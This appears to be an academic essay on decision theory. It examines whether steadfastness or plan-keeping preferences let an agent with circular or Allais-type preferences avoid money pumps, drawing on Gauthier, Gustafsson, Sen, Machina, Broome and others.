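Two farmers have fields that ripen at different times. Each would rather exchange help than harvest alone, but would most like to receive help without returning it. The farmer whose field ripens second must decide whether to help first. He expects that his neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once the first crop is in. So he doesn't help, and both harvest alone.

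They would both do better if the neighbour could sincerely promise to return the help. Gauthier concluded that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve a person's preferences, and judge an act by whether someone deliberating in the best way would choose it. When the time comes to keep the promise, the neighbour should keep it even though he would now prefer not to, unless keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

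The candidate can ask the same questions about her plan. Without one, she would have paid the dean $20 and ended up with A−. Assuming that she prefers C to A−, as in the Standard Money Pump, Gauthier's test gives these results for the Upfront Money Pump:

| Her plan | What she gets by keeping to it | Compared with A− | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | A | Better | Keep to the plan |
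| Refuse twice, then accept C | C | Better | Keep to the plan |
| Refuse once, then accept B | B | Worse | Free to abandon it |

If she plans to refuse every offer, the test requires her to turn down C, although she prefers it to A. The test does not determine which of the first two plans she should adopt.

Gustafsson replies that this reason for keeping to the plan later stops applying. When the agent makes her plan, the alternative is to pay the dean, which she has good reason to avoid. By the last offer, paying him is no longer an option, and the alternative to A is C, which she prefers. Keeping to the plan therefore no longer serves her ends. Gustafsson takes this point from Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning.

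Gustafsson's reply is strong if we judge the refusal of C on its own. Gauthier accepts that refusing C serves the candidate's preferences less well than accepting it, but he denies that we should judge the refusal that way. The reply also assumes that A− stops mattering once it is out of reach. This is separability, which resolute choosers reject, so the reply is unlikely to persuade him. Still, it is hard to accept, as Gauthier must, that the candidate is rational to take the contract she likes less after considering everything she cares about, when she has nothing more to gain from her plan.

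*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* contains a different objection, based on the example of someone who likes to stream a TV show during her coffee break. When the break starts, she prefers watching one episode to none, and none to two, because she won't finish her work if she watches two. After the first episode, she prefers two to one, though she still prefers one to none. If she foresees this change and always acts on her current preferences, she watches nothing and has a boring break.

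By Gauthier's test, she should stop after one episode. But by the preferences she has at that moment, the best way of deliberating would let her watch the second. So no single way of deliberating is best by her own preferences throughout, and it is unclear why she should follow the one that looked best earlier.

The candidate's preferences, like the farmers', don't change, so this objection does not apply to her directly. But her circular preferences cause a similar problem. Whichever contract a way of deliberating gets her, she prefers a way that would get her a different contract, so no way of deliberating is best for her. Under Gauthier's test, it can still be rational for her to keep a plan once she has made it, but he used the test because he thought it belonged to the best way of deliberating.

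Gauthier came to doubt that his argument about promises also applies to private resolutions. In 1996 he extended it to cases of temptation, but a year later he suggested that people regard others, but not their own earlier selves, as ends in themselves. The candidate has made no promise to the dean or anyone else, so this doubt applies to her.

One could instead deny that her preferences are the standard for judging her acts, a move the chapter on temptation considers. If the true standard also shifts, the original problem returns. If it stays the same and favours resisting temptation, then resisting is the best thing to do by that standard and needs no justification from an argument about ways of deliberating. Likewise, if keeping to her plan is part of what really matters to the candidate, refusing C is already her best option.

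Buchak's reasons have to do with risk, and her agents do not need circular preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her theory, people can differ in how willing they are to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad, and rational preferences may violate independence. The Allais paradox is the standard example. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

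| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. An extra chance of getting nothing bothers them more when they could have been certain of $2,400.

Now suppose that a person with these preferences can wait to choose until she knows whether the ticket number is 34 or lower. If it is, she chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 unless the number is 1. If it is higher, she gets $2,400 in the first pair of lotteries and nothing in the second. Beforehand, she would plan to take the certain money in the first pair and the gamble in the second. But once she knows that the number is 34 or lower, she faces the same choice in both pairs. If she cares only about the money she can still win and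 prefers one option to the other, she will want to abandon one of her plans.

An agent who follows her plan against her later preference gets the lottery she preferred at the outset. Gustafsson's reply applies here too. Once she knows the number is low, the higher tickets can no longer win her anything, so it is hard to see why she should still choose for the sake of the whole lottery. But this reply again relies on separability, which someone who values a lottery as a whole has some reason to resist. The candidate doesn't have that reason, because the dean's offers involve no risk.

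### Sen's commitment and Hausman's reply

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* more directly challenges the claim that preferences cover everything a person cares about. Besides proposing that people rank whole orderings, Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone ill, her concern for the victims is sympathy, because their suffering affects her own welfare. If hearing about it leaves her no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is commitment. She may then choose an act she expects to leave her worse off than another she could choose. Sen described this as a kind of counter-preferential choice.

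If Sen is right, the candidate could care about her plan without this showing up in her preferences, and the second premise of the argument would be false. But Sen mainly separates choice from personal welfare, which Gustafsson's overall preference was never meant to measure. A person who gives up an evening to campaign against torture may be choosing what she prefers overall, even if she would have enjoyed staying at home more.

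Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, replies to Sen along these lines. He takes a preference to be a total comparative ranking, in which the agent compares her options in every respect she considers relevant to her choice. These respects include her principles, so commitment helps determine what she prefers. In this sense of "preference", Sen's campaigner acts against her interests but not against her preferences.

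On Hausman's definition, overall preference includes steadfastness almost trivially, but it is less obvious that people have a total ranking at all. DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics* discusses a dispute about this between Hausman and the economists Infante and colleagues. In one example, Joe is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. He cares about his health and appearance and regrets his occasional sugar binges, so Hausman concludes that he truly prefers fruit.

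Infante and colleagues answer that Joe also values life's small pleasures. He thinks resoluteness is a virtue but spontaneity has its place, and he has to decide each time which the occasion calls for. He may choose cake when it is on display, then wish he had chosen fruit when he is in front of a mirror. If his judgment depends on what has his attention, he may have no single ranking that could include a preference for steadfastness. This possibility makes it difficult to apply the axioms to people like Joe. It matters less in a money pump, where the agent's preferences are fixed by stipulation.

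DesRoches argues that a commitment is more than a comparison between options. Joe's commitment to his health is stable, moves him emotionally, and gives him what he regards as good reasons to act. DesRoches calls the preferences that rest on such a commitment "values-based". He grants that they might count as second-order preferences, but denies that they are mere comparisons.

DesRoches may well be right about where Joe's preference comes from. But a preference for fruit that rests on a commitment to health is still a preference for fruit, and it can be part of Joe's overall ranking. DesRoches also describes a resolute Joe who chooses fruit as planned, although at that moment he doesn't consider it his best prospect. The dilemma applies here too. Either Joe's commitment counts in his judgement of what is best, in which case fruit may be his best prospect after all, or it doesn't, and he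 is acting against his judgement.

A further question is why the axioms should apply to anyone's overall preference. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that one can justify the core requirements of decision theory as good means to an agent's ends only if she wants her choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. This is a desire about how she chooses, so it is second-order in the looser sense. On Thoma's view, this desire gives her a reason to follow the axioms.

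Steele's objection largely survives Thoma's argument. Even if the candidate has no desire for stable dispositions and nobody can show her that she should obey the axioms, her overall preference will still reflect any concern she has for her plan, so a separate second-order preference will still be redundant. Thoma's argument is a greater threat to the wider claim that circular preferences are irrational for everyone.

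### What a preference about preferences can still do

Watson objects to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is just another desire in the conflict, and this supports the critics of the second-order approach. An addict may want to stop wanting the drug, but he may just as well want to stop wanting to stop. The candidate's steadfastness can outweigh her taste for C only if she cares more about being steadfast, whatever level a philosopher assigns to that preference.

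Watson thought that a person's values, her judgements about what is worth doing, could have an authority that her desires lack. He also thought that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is best, not which of their desires they want to act on. This fits the candidate, who must decide whether to accept C.

But not every second-order preference is as easy to absorb as a preference for steadfastness. If the candidate wants to keep to her plan, this directly favours refusing C. A smoker, by contrast, might wish he had no craving for cigarettes. If the craving will be the same tomorrow whether or not he smokes tonight, his wish gives him no reason to abstain, though it would give him a reason to take a pill that removed the craving.

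His preferences might run as follows, from best to worst:

1. He doesn't smoke and has no craving.
2. He smokes and has a craving.
3. He doesn't smoke and has a craving.
4. He smokes and has no craving.

While he has the craving, he prefers to smoke, but he would pay for the pill. Both attitudes appear in a single ranking of outcomes, and neither overrides the other. This is in the spirit of Jeffrey's notation, in which a sentence about a man's preferences can be ranked like any other sentence. The ranking reflects his wish without placing "doesn't smoke" above "smokes".

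In the strict sense, a second-order preference is about acts that would change or preserve the agent's preferences. None of the options in the dean's decision tree does that, so the candidate's wish that she preferred A to C would give her no reason to refuse any of the dean's offers. The second-order approach must therefore rely on the looser sense, and Steele's objection applies most easily to preferences of that kind.

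Absorption also has a limit. The smoker's four outcomes mention a craving, which we can describe without knowing how he ranks the outcomes. But he might instead wish that his overall ranking were different. To include that wish in the outcomes, we would have to describe them partly by how he ranks them, and we can't state his ranking until we have described the outcomes. A more careful construction might avoid this circularity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steele and Stefánsson call the work by Jeffrey and Sen on fitting higher-order preferences into the theory "preliminary".

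Even where absorption works, a ranking doesn't show why the agent ranks the outcomes that way. The smoker may want to lose his craving because cigarettes are expensive, or because he is ashamed of being an addict. He could rank his four outcomes in the same order either way, but Frankfurt would have cared a great deal about the difference. Likewise, if the candidate prefers refusing C to accepting it, her ranking doesn't show whether she values her plan or has come to care more about prestige.

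Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that expected utility theory cannot describe an agent's reasons for her preferences. They point to a framework by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that can, because it makes preferences depend on the properties the agent sees in each option. Some of these properties belong to the option itself, such as the prestige of a full professorship. Others belong to the option in a particular context, and these naturally include whether taking it would keep to an earlier plan. A theorist could use this framework to explain that the candidate refuses C because of her plan, and still give her only one overall ranking.

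## Outcomes that record whether the plan was kept

If the candidate's wish to keep to her plans belongs in her overall preference, a defender can include it there. Gustafsson calls this the Fine-Grained Approach. An agent who follows it prefers to stick to the plan she has adopted, so her final outcomes include whether she reached them by doing so. Her preference for sticking to the plan is then an ordinary first-order preference. Gustafsson grants that Steele's objection to a separate second-order preference does not apply to this proposal.

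Amartya Sen described such outcomes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). He distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is only what a person ends up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the choice was made. A guest at a garden party would like the most comfortable chair and would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he won't rush over to claim it. He would end up in the same chair either way, so his preferences look inconsistent only if we leave out who chose it. The candidate cares about a different part of the process, her own earlier decision, but we can describe her outcomes in the same way.

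### One reversal in the Upfront Money Pump

The outcome (A, kept) is the one in which the candidate holds contract A and has kept to her plan, and (C, broken) is the one in which she holds C and has broken it. In the Upfront Money Pump, the dean offers her A−, then B, then C. If she has planned to refuse every offer, she can reach four outcomes: (A−, broken), (B, broken), (C, broken) and (A, kept).

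Suppose that she prefers (A, kept) to (C, broken), and otherwise ranks these four outcomes as she ranks the contracts. Backward induction then goes as follows:

1. At the last offer, she chooses between (C, broken) and (A, kept), so she refuses.
2. When the dean offers B, she foresees that refusing will leave her with (A, kept). She prefers A to B even as a contract, so she refuses.
3. When he asks for $20 at the start, she foresees the same result. She prefers A to A−, so she refuses that too, and she ends up with the full professorship and all her money.

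At the first two offers she acts on preferences she already had. Only the last comparison has changed. Judging by the contracts alone, she would prefer C, but her plan now makes her prefer A overall. She never acts against her overall preference.

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), the choices that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz derive all end the dealing, whereas the steadfast candidate's refusals keep it going, so she has to rely on her later self twice. But she only has to trust that she will keep choosing rationally after a rational refusal, which is much easier to accept than trusting that she will do so after an irrational one.

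Other plans require other reversals:

| Her plan | Preference between contracts that has to reverse | What she gets if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | C over A | A |
| Refuse twice, then accept C | B over C | C |
| Refuse once, then accept B | A− over B | B |
| Pay at once | None | A− |

The second row assumes that she prefers C to A−, as in the Standard Money Pump. In each of the first three rows, a single reversal is enough to keep her from paying the dean, and without it she pays him. In the last row she pays him anyway, because she planned to.

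Her preferences are still circular after the reversal, because she ranks outcomes with the same record by contract. She prefers (A, broken) to (B, broken), (B, broken) to (C, broken), and (C, broken) to (A, broken), which violates transitivity. If her ranking of the contracts were not circular, she would satisfy the axiom, but she would not have needed a plan to protect her from the dean. So the fine-grained approach can explain how someone with circular preferences avoids paying in this tree, but it does not show that her preferences conform to expected utility theory.

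### The plan changes the facts

Before she makes any plan, the candidate prefers (A, kept) to (C, broken), and she prefers C to A when she has no plan that bears on the choice. Adopting the plan leaves both preferences as they were but changes which outcomes her options lead to. Accepting the last offer, which would have given her C with no plan to break, now gives her C with a broken plan.

By comparison, someone might like to walk to work when it is dry and take the bus when it rains. If it starts to rain, she takes the bus, but she hasn't changed her mind about walking in the rain. She had the same preferences all morning, and the weather determined which of them applied.

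The fine-grained approach therefore lets the agent keep all her original preferences, which is an advantage over what Gustafsson calls the Revision Approach. An agent who instead comes to prefer A to C when she adopts her plan gives up her original preferences, and so more or less concedes that they were at fault.

Another of Gustafsson's objections to revision is harder to avoid. An agent can refuse the first offer with or without having adopted a plan, and a complete decision tree should show both options. If adopting the plan is an extra option, one can attach a penalty to it large enough to deter her, which returns her to the original predicament. The fine-grained candidate also has these two ways of refusing, and they lead to different outcomes, so the same objection seems to apply to her.

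She could answer that she made her plan on the way to the dean's office, having heard what he was going to offer. By the time the dealing starts, the plan is a fact about her past, like the contract she already holds. This is a good answer to the question of how she should deal with the dean once she has a plan, but it doesn't explain why she made that plan. If she expects to keep any plan she makes, she chooses between (A, kept), (A−, kept), (B, kept) and (C, kept), and her preferences among these are still circular. The lenient rule that Gustafsson considers would still let her choose the plan to keep A, but her steadfastness gives her no reason to choose it over the other plans.

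### Minding exploitation instead

Someone who doesn't care about her plans might still mind paying for what she could have kept for free. To describe her preferences, we need outcomes such as A−-when-she-could-have-kept-A. Gustafsson credits this idea to a 1986 article by the philosopher Frederic Schick, and says that Paul Anand made much the same point in 1993, in terms of a counterfactual analysis of preference.

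In *Exploitable Preference Changes*, he also cites McClennen (2009) for the fine-grained approach and for an overriding preference not to be money pumped. But McClennen's main argument there is that an agent can become a money pump only if she reasons by backward induction, and that there is no reason to think the conclusions of backward induction are relevant to money-pump offers. A defender of finer outcomes need not go so far, since the steadfast candidate used backward induction at every step and kept her money.

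An anti-exploitation preference leads to a different contract. Suppose that the candidate has no plan, ranks the contracts as before, and will accept a worse contract to avoid being exploited. In the Upfront Money Pump, she reasons as follows:

1. At the last offer, neither option involves paying the dean. She prefers C to A, so she would accept C.
2. When he offers B, she foresees that refusing would lead to C. She prefers B and would accept it.
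3. When he asks for $20, she foresees that refusing would lead to B. As a contract she prefers A− to B, but accepting A− would mean paying for something she could have kept for free. She refuses, and at the next offer she takes B.

She ends up with B, the associate professorship at $5,500. The dean gets nothing from her, but she prefers A to B and could have kept A by refusing every offer. She even prefers A− to B as a contract, so if she had not minded exploitation as such, losing the $20 would have bothered her less than moving from A to B. Suppose again that she would pay up to $200 to swap B for A. Then, to avoid losing $20, she has accepted a contract she considers $200 worse than A.

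In the Standard Money Pump, by contrast, the same preference leads her to keep A, because she foresees that she would end up with B if she made the first swap.

| What she cares about | Upfront Money Pump | Standard Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| The contracts alone | A− | C |
| The contracts and a plan to keep A | A | A |
| The contracts and not being exploited | B | A |

The results differ because the preferences apply at different points in the tree. In the Upfront Money Pump, the payment comes first, so a preference against being exploited changes her first choice but not her predictions about the later ones. Her preference for steadfastness applies at the last offer, and her two earlier refusals follow from it. In the Standard Money Pump, the payment comes last, so a preference against being exploited changes the prediction on which all her earlier choices depend.

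The effect of steadfastness in the Standard Money Pump also depends on her plan. If she planned to swap twice and keep B, she must prefer (B, kept) to (A−, broken) in order to refuse the last offer. She must also prefer (B, kept) to (A, broken), or she won't accept the first offer, since she can foresee that the plan will get her B and, setting the plan aside, she would rather have A. A sophisticated chooser therefore needs two reversals for this plan, and only the first concerns refusing to pay the dean.

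### A gamble in two stages

Finer outcomes can also help people whose preferences are not circular. Suppose that an agent has an 11% chance of reaching a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble. The gamble gives her $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. If she doesn't reach the choice, she gets nothing. Before she finds out, her two possible plans give her these chances:

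| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the gamble | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Take the million | 0% | 11% | 89% |

This is one half of the Allais paradox with larger prizes. Many people would plan to take the gamble, because ten chances in a hundred are nearly as good as eleven and the prize is five times as large. But if the agent reaches the choice, keeping to the plan means giving up a certain million for a gamble that may leave her with nothing, and many people who made that plan would now prefer the million.

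If she foresees this, she may wish she could choose the gamble before learning whether she has reached the choice. In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, Wakker argues that every violation of independence leads to such an aversion to information in some situation.

If outcomes also record whether she kept to her plan, the gamble gives her a 10/11 chance of ($5 million, kept) and a 1/11 chance of ($0, kept), and the alternative is ($1 million, broken) for certain. If she cares enough about keeping to her plan, she prefers the gamble and is no longer tempted to break the plan. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0 for her, $1 million a utility of 100, and $5 million a utility of 105. Ignoring the plan, the gamble has an expected utility of about 95.5, less than that of the million. If keeping to her plan adds 10 to the utility of any outcome, the gamble's expected utility is about 105.5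 and the utility of the million with a broken plan is still 100, so she gambles.

But someone with these utilities would not have planned to gamble. At the outset, the plan to gamble is worth 0.10 × 105 = 10.5 and the plan to take the million 0.11 × 100 = 11. She expects to keep whichever plan she makes, so the extra 10 is added to both and makes no difference. This does not depend on the numbers. With the utility of nothing set at 0, planning to gamble is better when

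0.10 · u($5 million) > 0.11 · u($1 million).

Dividing both sides by 0.11 gives the condition under which she would prefer the gamble at the later choice even without a plan. If she maximises expected utility, and her outcomes record only the money and whether she kept her plan, she will never make a plan here that she would prefer to break if she cared only about the money.

Steadfastness can therefore explain why the agent keeps the plan to gamble, but not why she made it. For that, either her preferences must still violate independence, or her outcomes must record something else that matters to her, such as the risks she has run.

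In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina defended agents whose preferences at a choice point depend on the risks they have already borne. When his agent reaches the choice, she remembers that she has just escaped an 89% chance of nothing, and she still evaluates the options as parts of the whole lottery. She compares a 10% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $1 million, as she did at the outset, so she again chooses the gamble.

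In the other half of the Allais paradox, the agent gets $1 million if she doesn't reach the choice. Planning to take the million at the choice therefore guarantees her $1 million, while planning to gamble leaves a 1% chance of nothing. Many people prefer the certain million at the outset. Machina's agent still prefers it when she reaches the choice, even though her options there are the same as in the first half.

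Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, explains how this differs from McClennen's approach. An agent needs strength of will to resist a temptation, but Machina's agent has no temptation to resist, because after the first stage she still considers the planned choice best. Etchart-Vincent says this is also true of Machina's everyday examples, the best known of which is a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. But Etchart-Vincent doubts that keeping to a plan is generally so easy. The few experiments she cites suggest that people mostly disregard the earlier parts of the tree and depart from their plans, so Machina's agent may be a poor description of most people even if that agent is rational.

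Gustafsson also cites Machina for the fine-grained approach, but Machina's agent doesn't need a steadfastness preference. She would gamble even if she had made no plan, because the 89% risk is part of her past whether or not she planned for it. To describe her outcomes more finely, we would have to write "$1 million, after escaping an 89% chance of nothing" instead of "$1 million, plan broken".

Machina did not need finer outcomes for his defence either. He could leave the outcomes as sums of money and let the agent's preferences between them vary with her history. She then violates separability. Critics assume that only what lies ahead should matter to her. In a passage that Etchart-Vincent quotes, Machina replied that this assumption is "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability that non-EU maximizers reject". If we instead write her history into the outcomes, her choice depends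 only on outcomes she can still reach, so she satisfies separability. But she does so only because those outcomes describe parts of the tree she can no longer reach.

The choice between these descriptions affects how she can work out what to do. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that without separability an agent can't in general solve a decision tree by working backwards from the end. She may have to compare whole strategies, and even a medium-sized tree can have too many to compare. Finer outcomes let her use backward induction again if she can write down the record before she starts. This is easy when the record is about a plan she has already made, but it can be much harder when the record is about risk, as one of Jaffray's examples shows.

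His example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent dislikes unknown chances, so she prefers a bet of 100 on red to the same bet on black or on yellow. She can choose between two courses:

- *Down* gives her a small sum ε for certain, and a further 100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black or the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
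- *Up* lets her see how the coin lands before she bets. She may then bet on red, or take a bonus of 2ε and bet on black after heads or on yellow after tails.

If she goes up and always takes the bonus, she wins in exactly the same cases as with Down and is better off by ε whatever happens. Her chance of winning is exactly one third, because she is equally likely to bet on black and on yellow, which together make up two thirds of the balls. But once the coin has landed, she faces a bet on one colour in unknown proportion, and she foresees that she will then prefer red. Betting on red whichever way the coin lands also gives her a chance of one third, but without the bonus, so she goes down and is certain to end up with ε less than if she had gone up and always taken the bonus.

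A steadfast agent can plan to go up and take the bonus, and keep to the plan however the coin lands. An agent who considers only the risks she has run has a harder task, because she can't describe the outcomes after heads until she knows what she would have done after tails, and vice versa. After heads, the bet on black is attractive as half of a hedge only if she would have bet on yellow after tails. Jaffray makes the same point with a variant in which the bet available after tails is also on black. The agent then probably does best to plan on betting red both times, although the options after heads haven't changed.

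### Prizes that cannot be won

Finer outcomes also create a technical problem for the axioms, which apply to every prospect one can form from the agent's final outcomes. Independence, for example, covers mixtures of any two outcomes with any third. This is harmless when the outcomes are sums of money, because a lottery can pay $1 million in any circumstances, but some of the finer outcomes cannot be prizes in the same lottery.

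We can write down a prospect that gives a probability of one half to "nothing, after turning down a certain million" and one half to "a million, when nothing else was on offer". No single choice could lead to that prospect, because the first outcome requires that the agent had an alternative and the second requires that the agent had none.

The candidate's outcomes raise a similar problem. Suppose her plan is to refuse every offer, and we want a lottery that gives her an even chance of (A, kept) and (C, broken). If the dean tosses a coin and imposes contract C on her when it lands tails, she has C but hasn't broken her plan, since she accepted nothing. If she tosses the coin herself to decide whether to accept C, she has given up her plan before the coin lands. Breaking a plan is something she does, so it is unclear how it could be a lottery prize.

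In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome calls the general assumption the *rectangular field assumption*. In a table with a column for each way the world might turn out, a prospect is a row with an outcome in each column. The assumption is that every way of filling in a row gives a prospect that the agent can rank. Broome recognises that this is hard to accept when the outcomes include things like the agent's feelings about what she might have had, because some rows then describe impossible situations.

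Gustafsson notes a related consequence for money pumps. If final outcomes include information about the rest of the tree, they can occur only in trees that match that information, so the decision problems he has relied on may no longer be possible. Even if they are possible, the agent may no longer have the preferences he assumes in his arguments. This concession matters because his money-pump argument for independence includes the possibility of the relevant tree as a separate premise.

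One reply is that the agent can rank prospects that nobody could offer her. On Gustafsson's dispositional account of preference, she only needs to be able to compare their descriptions, even if neither could come true. He similarly suggests that sourings such as A− need to exist only as possibilities, or that one could use a logic that allows talk of things without implying that they exist. The first suggestion doesn't cover impossible lotteries, but the second might.

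However, it is hard to know what someone is ranking when she ranks a lottery whose prizes contradict each other. The dean also can't build a money pump from such lotteries, so the threat of exploitation is no reason to rank them as the axioms require. This reply is therefore more useful to someone who accepts the axioms on other grounds than to Gustafsson, who defends them with money pumps.

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory is another way to avoid the problem. In it, agents rank propositions, such as "I keep to my plan and hold contract A", and a gamble is a proposition that could turn out true in several ways. The theory does not require every outcome to be available in every circumstance, so it can leave out the contradictory lotteries. But it makes strong assumptions of its own, and an agent's preferences usually determine her probabilities and utilities less precisely than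 in theories that use the full range of lotteries.

Recording less in each outcome also reduces the problem. An outcome that describes the dean's whole tree can occur only in that tree, while (A, kept) can occur in any decision problem where the candidate makes a plan that leads to A and carries it out. This is a good reason to prefer the simple pairs to full histories, but it doesn't solve the problem that a coin toss, rather than the candidate's own choice, would have to determine that her plan is broken.

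The difficulty also weakens Steele's objection to the second-order approach. Steadfastness still belongs in the candidate's overall preference, because she can compare (A, kept) with (C, broken) when the dean makes his last offer. Transitivity still applies to these comparisons. But independence and continuity concern lotteries, and some of the lotteries they require could never be on offer, so the claim that the axioms apply to her overall preference needs qualification. A critic could restrict the axioms to possible lotteries, but would then have to show that enough remain to give the agent a utility function.

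## When two outcomes may be counted as different

A theorist could add many details when describing the candidate's outcomes, including whether she kept her plan. If there is no limit on such details, a theorist can make any sequence of choices satisfy the axioms, so the axioms rule nothing out. John Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

### Redescribing the cycle away

Suppose the dean offers the candidate her three contracts two at a time, on separate days. She takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. A theorist who wants to defend her can treat A as two outcomes, depending on what else was on offer. Her choices then fit this ranking, from best to worst:

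1. A, when the alternative was B
2. B
3. C
4. A, when the alternative was C

The ranking contains no cycle, and the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent it. The same method works in the Upfront Money Pump, where she pays $20 for a contract she could have kept. If "A−, after paying at the first offer" has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, she maximised her utility by paying. If she had done something else, the theorist could have assigned the 1 to the outcome of that choice instead. Gustafsson accepts that without some restriction, any alleged violation of a requirement like transitivity would disappear under a finer description.

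Banning such redescriptions would go too far. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells Amartya Sen's example of a guest who picks one of two fruits and leaves the other for his host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices form a cycle, yet he seems sensible, because he turned down the big apple only when taking it would have left his host with the small one.

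Broome's own example is less clear-cut. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. This explanation splits "home" into two outcomes, just as the theorist split A. A satisfactory rule would allow the guest's redescription, forbid the theorist's, and settle Maurice's case.

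### Broome's and Gustafsson's rules

Broome suggested two rules. Under his *principle of individuation*, a theorist should distinguish two outcomes exactly when some difference between them could make it rational to prefer one to the other. His *requirement of indifference* lets a theorist distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes, but the agent must be indifferent between two of them unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one.

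Both rules bring back the candidate's cycle. She ranks the contracts by pay and prestige, and contract A has the same pay and prestige whatever else the dean offers. If nothing else about the alternative gives her a reason to care, the principle of individuation counts the top and bottom of the four-place ranking as the same outcome. The requirement of indifference counts them as different but requires her to be indifferent between them, which she can't be if she ranks one above B and C and the other below them.

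Gustafsson proposes a slightly different rule, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. A theorist should treat two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between having one for certain and having the other for certain. His rule differs from Broome's when two outcomes are so unlike that a rational agent would neither prefer one nor be indifferent, as perhaps with a life as a monk and a life as a racing driver. Broome's principle would then absurdly count them as the same outcome, because it would never be rational to prefer one to the other, while Gustafsson's rule counts them as different.

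One objection to Gustafsson's rule is that it might make identity intransitive. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can tell one from three. If rationality requires her to be indifferent wherever she tastes no difference, then by the rule one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson answers that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three.

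His rule also helps when outcomes are described in terms of the rest of the decision tree, since such descriptions can make a money pump impossible to build. Suppose that Maurice also prefers mountaineering to "home, when the only alternative was Rome". His preferences are then cyclic even after the redescription, but nobody can exploit him, because nobody can offer him that choice. Once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative to home. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may rationally care about being a coward, but not about what the alternative was. Under his rule, "home, when the only alternative was Rome" is therefore the same outcome as "home, without being a coward". Maurice could face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, for instance if everyone knew he had climbed the same mountain the week before, so an exploiter could build the pump.

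The candidate holds the full professorship in both "A, plan kept" and "A, no plan made". Under both Broome's principle and Gustafsson's rule, these outcomes count as different if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and as the same if rationality requires her to be indifferent.

Suppose that a rational agent may never care whether she keeps or breaks a plan. Then "C, plan broken" is also the same outcome as "C, no plan made". The candidate prefers C to A when she has no plan, and the fine-grained approach requires her to prefer A to C when she has planned to keep A. She would then have to rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders, so she must give up one of these preferences. If she gives up the preference for A, she would accept the dean's last offer and would therefore pay him at the start.

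It would not be enough for a critic to show that the two outcomes with A are the same. Some people hate breaking a plan but take no satisfaction in having kept one. Such a candidate could be indifferent between "A, plan kept" and "A, no plan made", and have this ranking:

1. C, no plan made
2. A, with or without a plan
3. C, plan broken

This ranking is transitive, and she still turns down the last offer if she has planned to. To rule this out, the critic also has to show that it is irrational to mind having broken a plan.

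### Letting the agent's concerns decide

James Dreier (1996) thinks that Broome's rules constrain people too much. As Mamou reports his view, Maurice may have his circular preferences as long as he really cares how staying at home relates to the alternative. If he hasn't noticed the circle, or has noticed it but doesn't care, he is irrational. To find out whether he really cares, we can ask him to compare mountaineering with staying at home when Rome was the alternative. He can never face this choice, but he can imagine it, and if he prefers staying at home, he passes the test.

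The dean's candidate fails a test of this kind. Asked to compare C with "A, when the alternative was B", she considers pay and prestige as usual and prefers C. But she prefers that version of A to B, and B to C, so her preferences still form a cycle. On Dreier's view, a theorist therefore can't defend her preferences by attributing to her concerns she doesn't have.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test can give the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever the alternative was, so she fails Dreier's test, although her choices make sense. The outcome we should have split is Rome. Someone with Mauricette's reasons might also happen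 to pass the test, even though her feelings about staying at home don't explain her choices.

Plan-keeping has the same complication. We could ask the candidate to compare "A, no plan made" with "C, plan broken". If she hates breaking plans, she prefers A, even though she prefers C as a contract. But if she values keeping plans and doesn't mind breaking them, she prefers C. To detect that she values keeping plans, we have to ask her to compare "A, plan kept" with "C, no plan made".

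Mamou notes that Dreier could extend his test to every imaginary comparison, but finds it implausible that an agent should have to go through them all. This is a fair complaint about the complex choices of ordinary life. In the candidate's case, two comparisons are enough, because if she is indifferent to both keeping and breaking her plan, she can't consistently prefer A with the plan and C without it.

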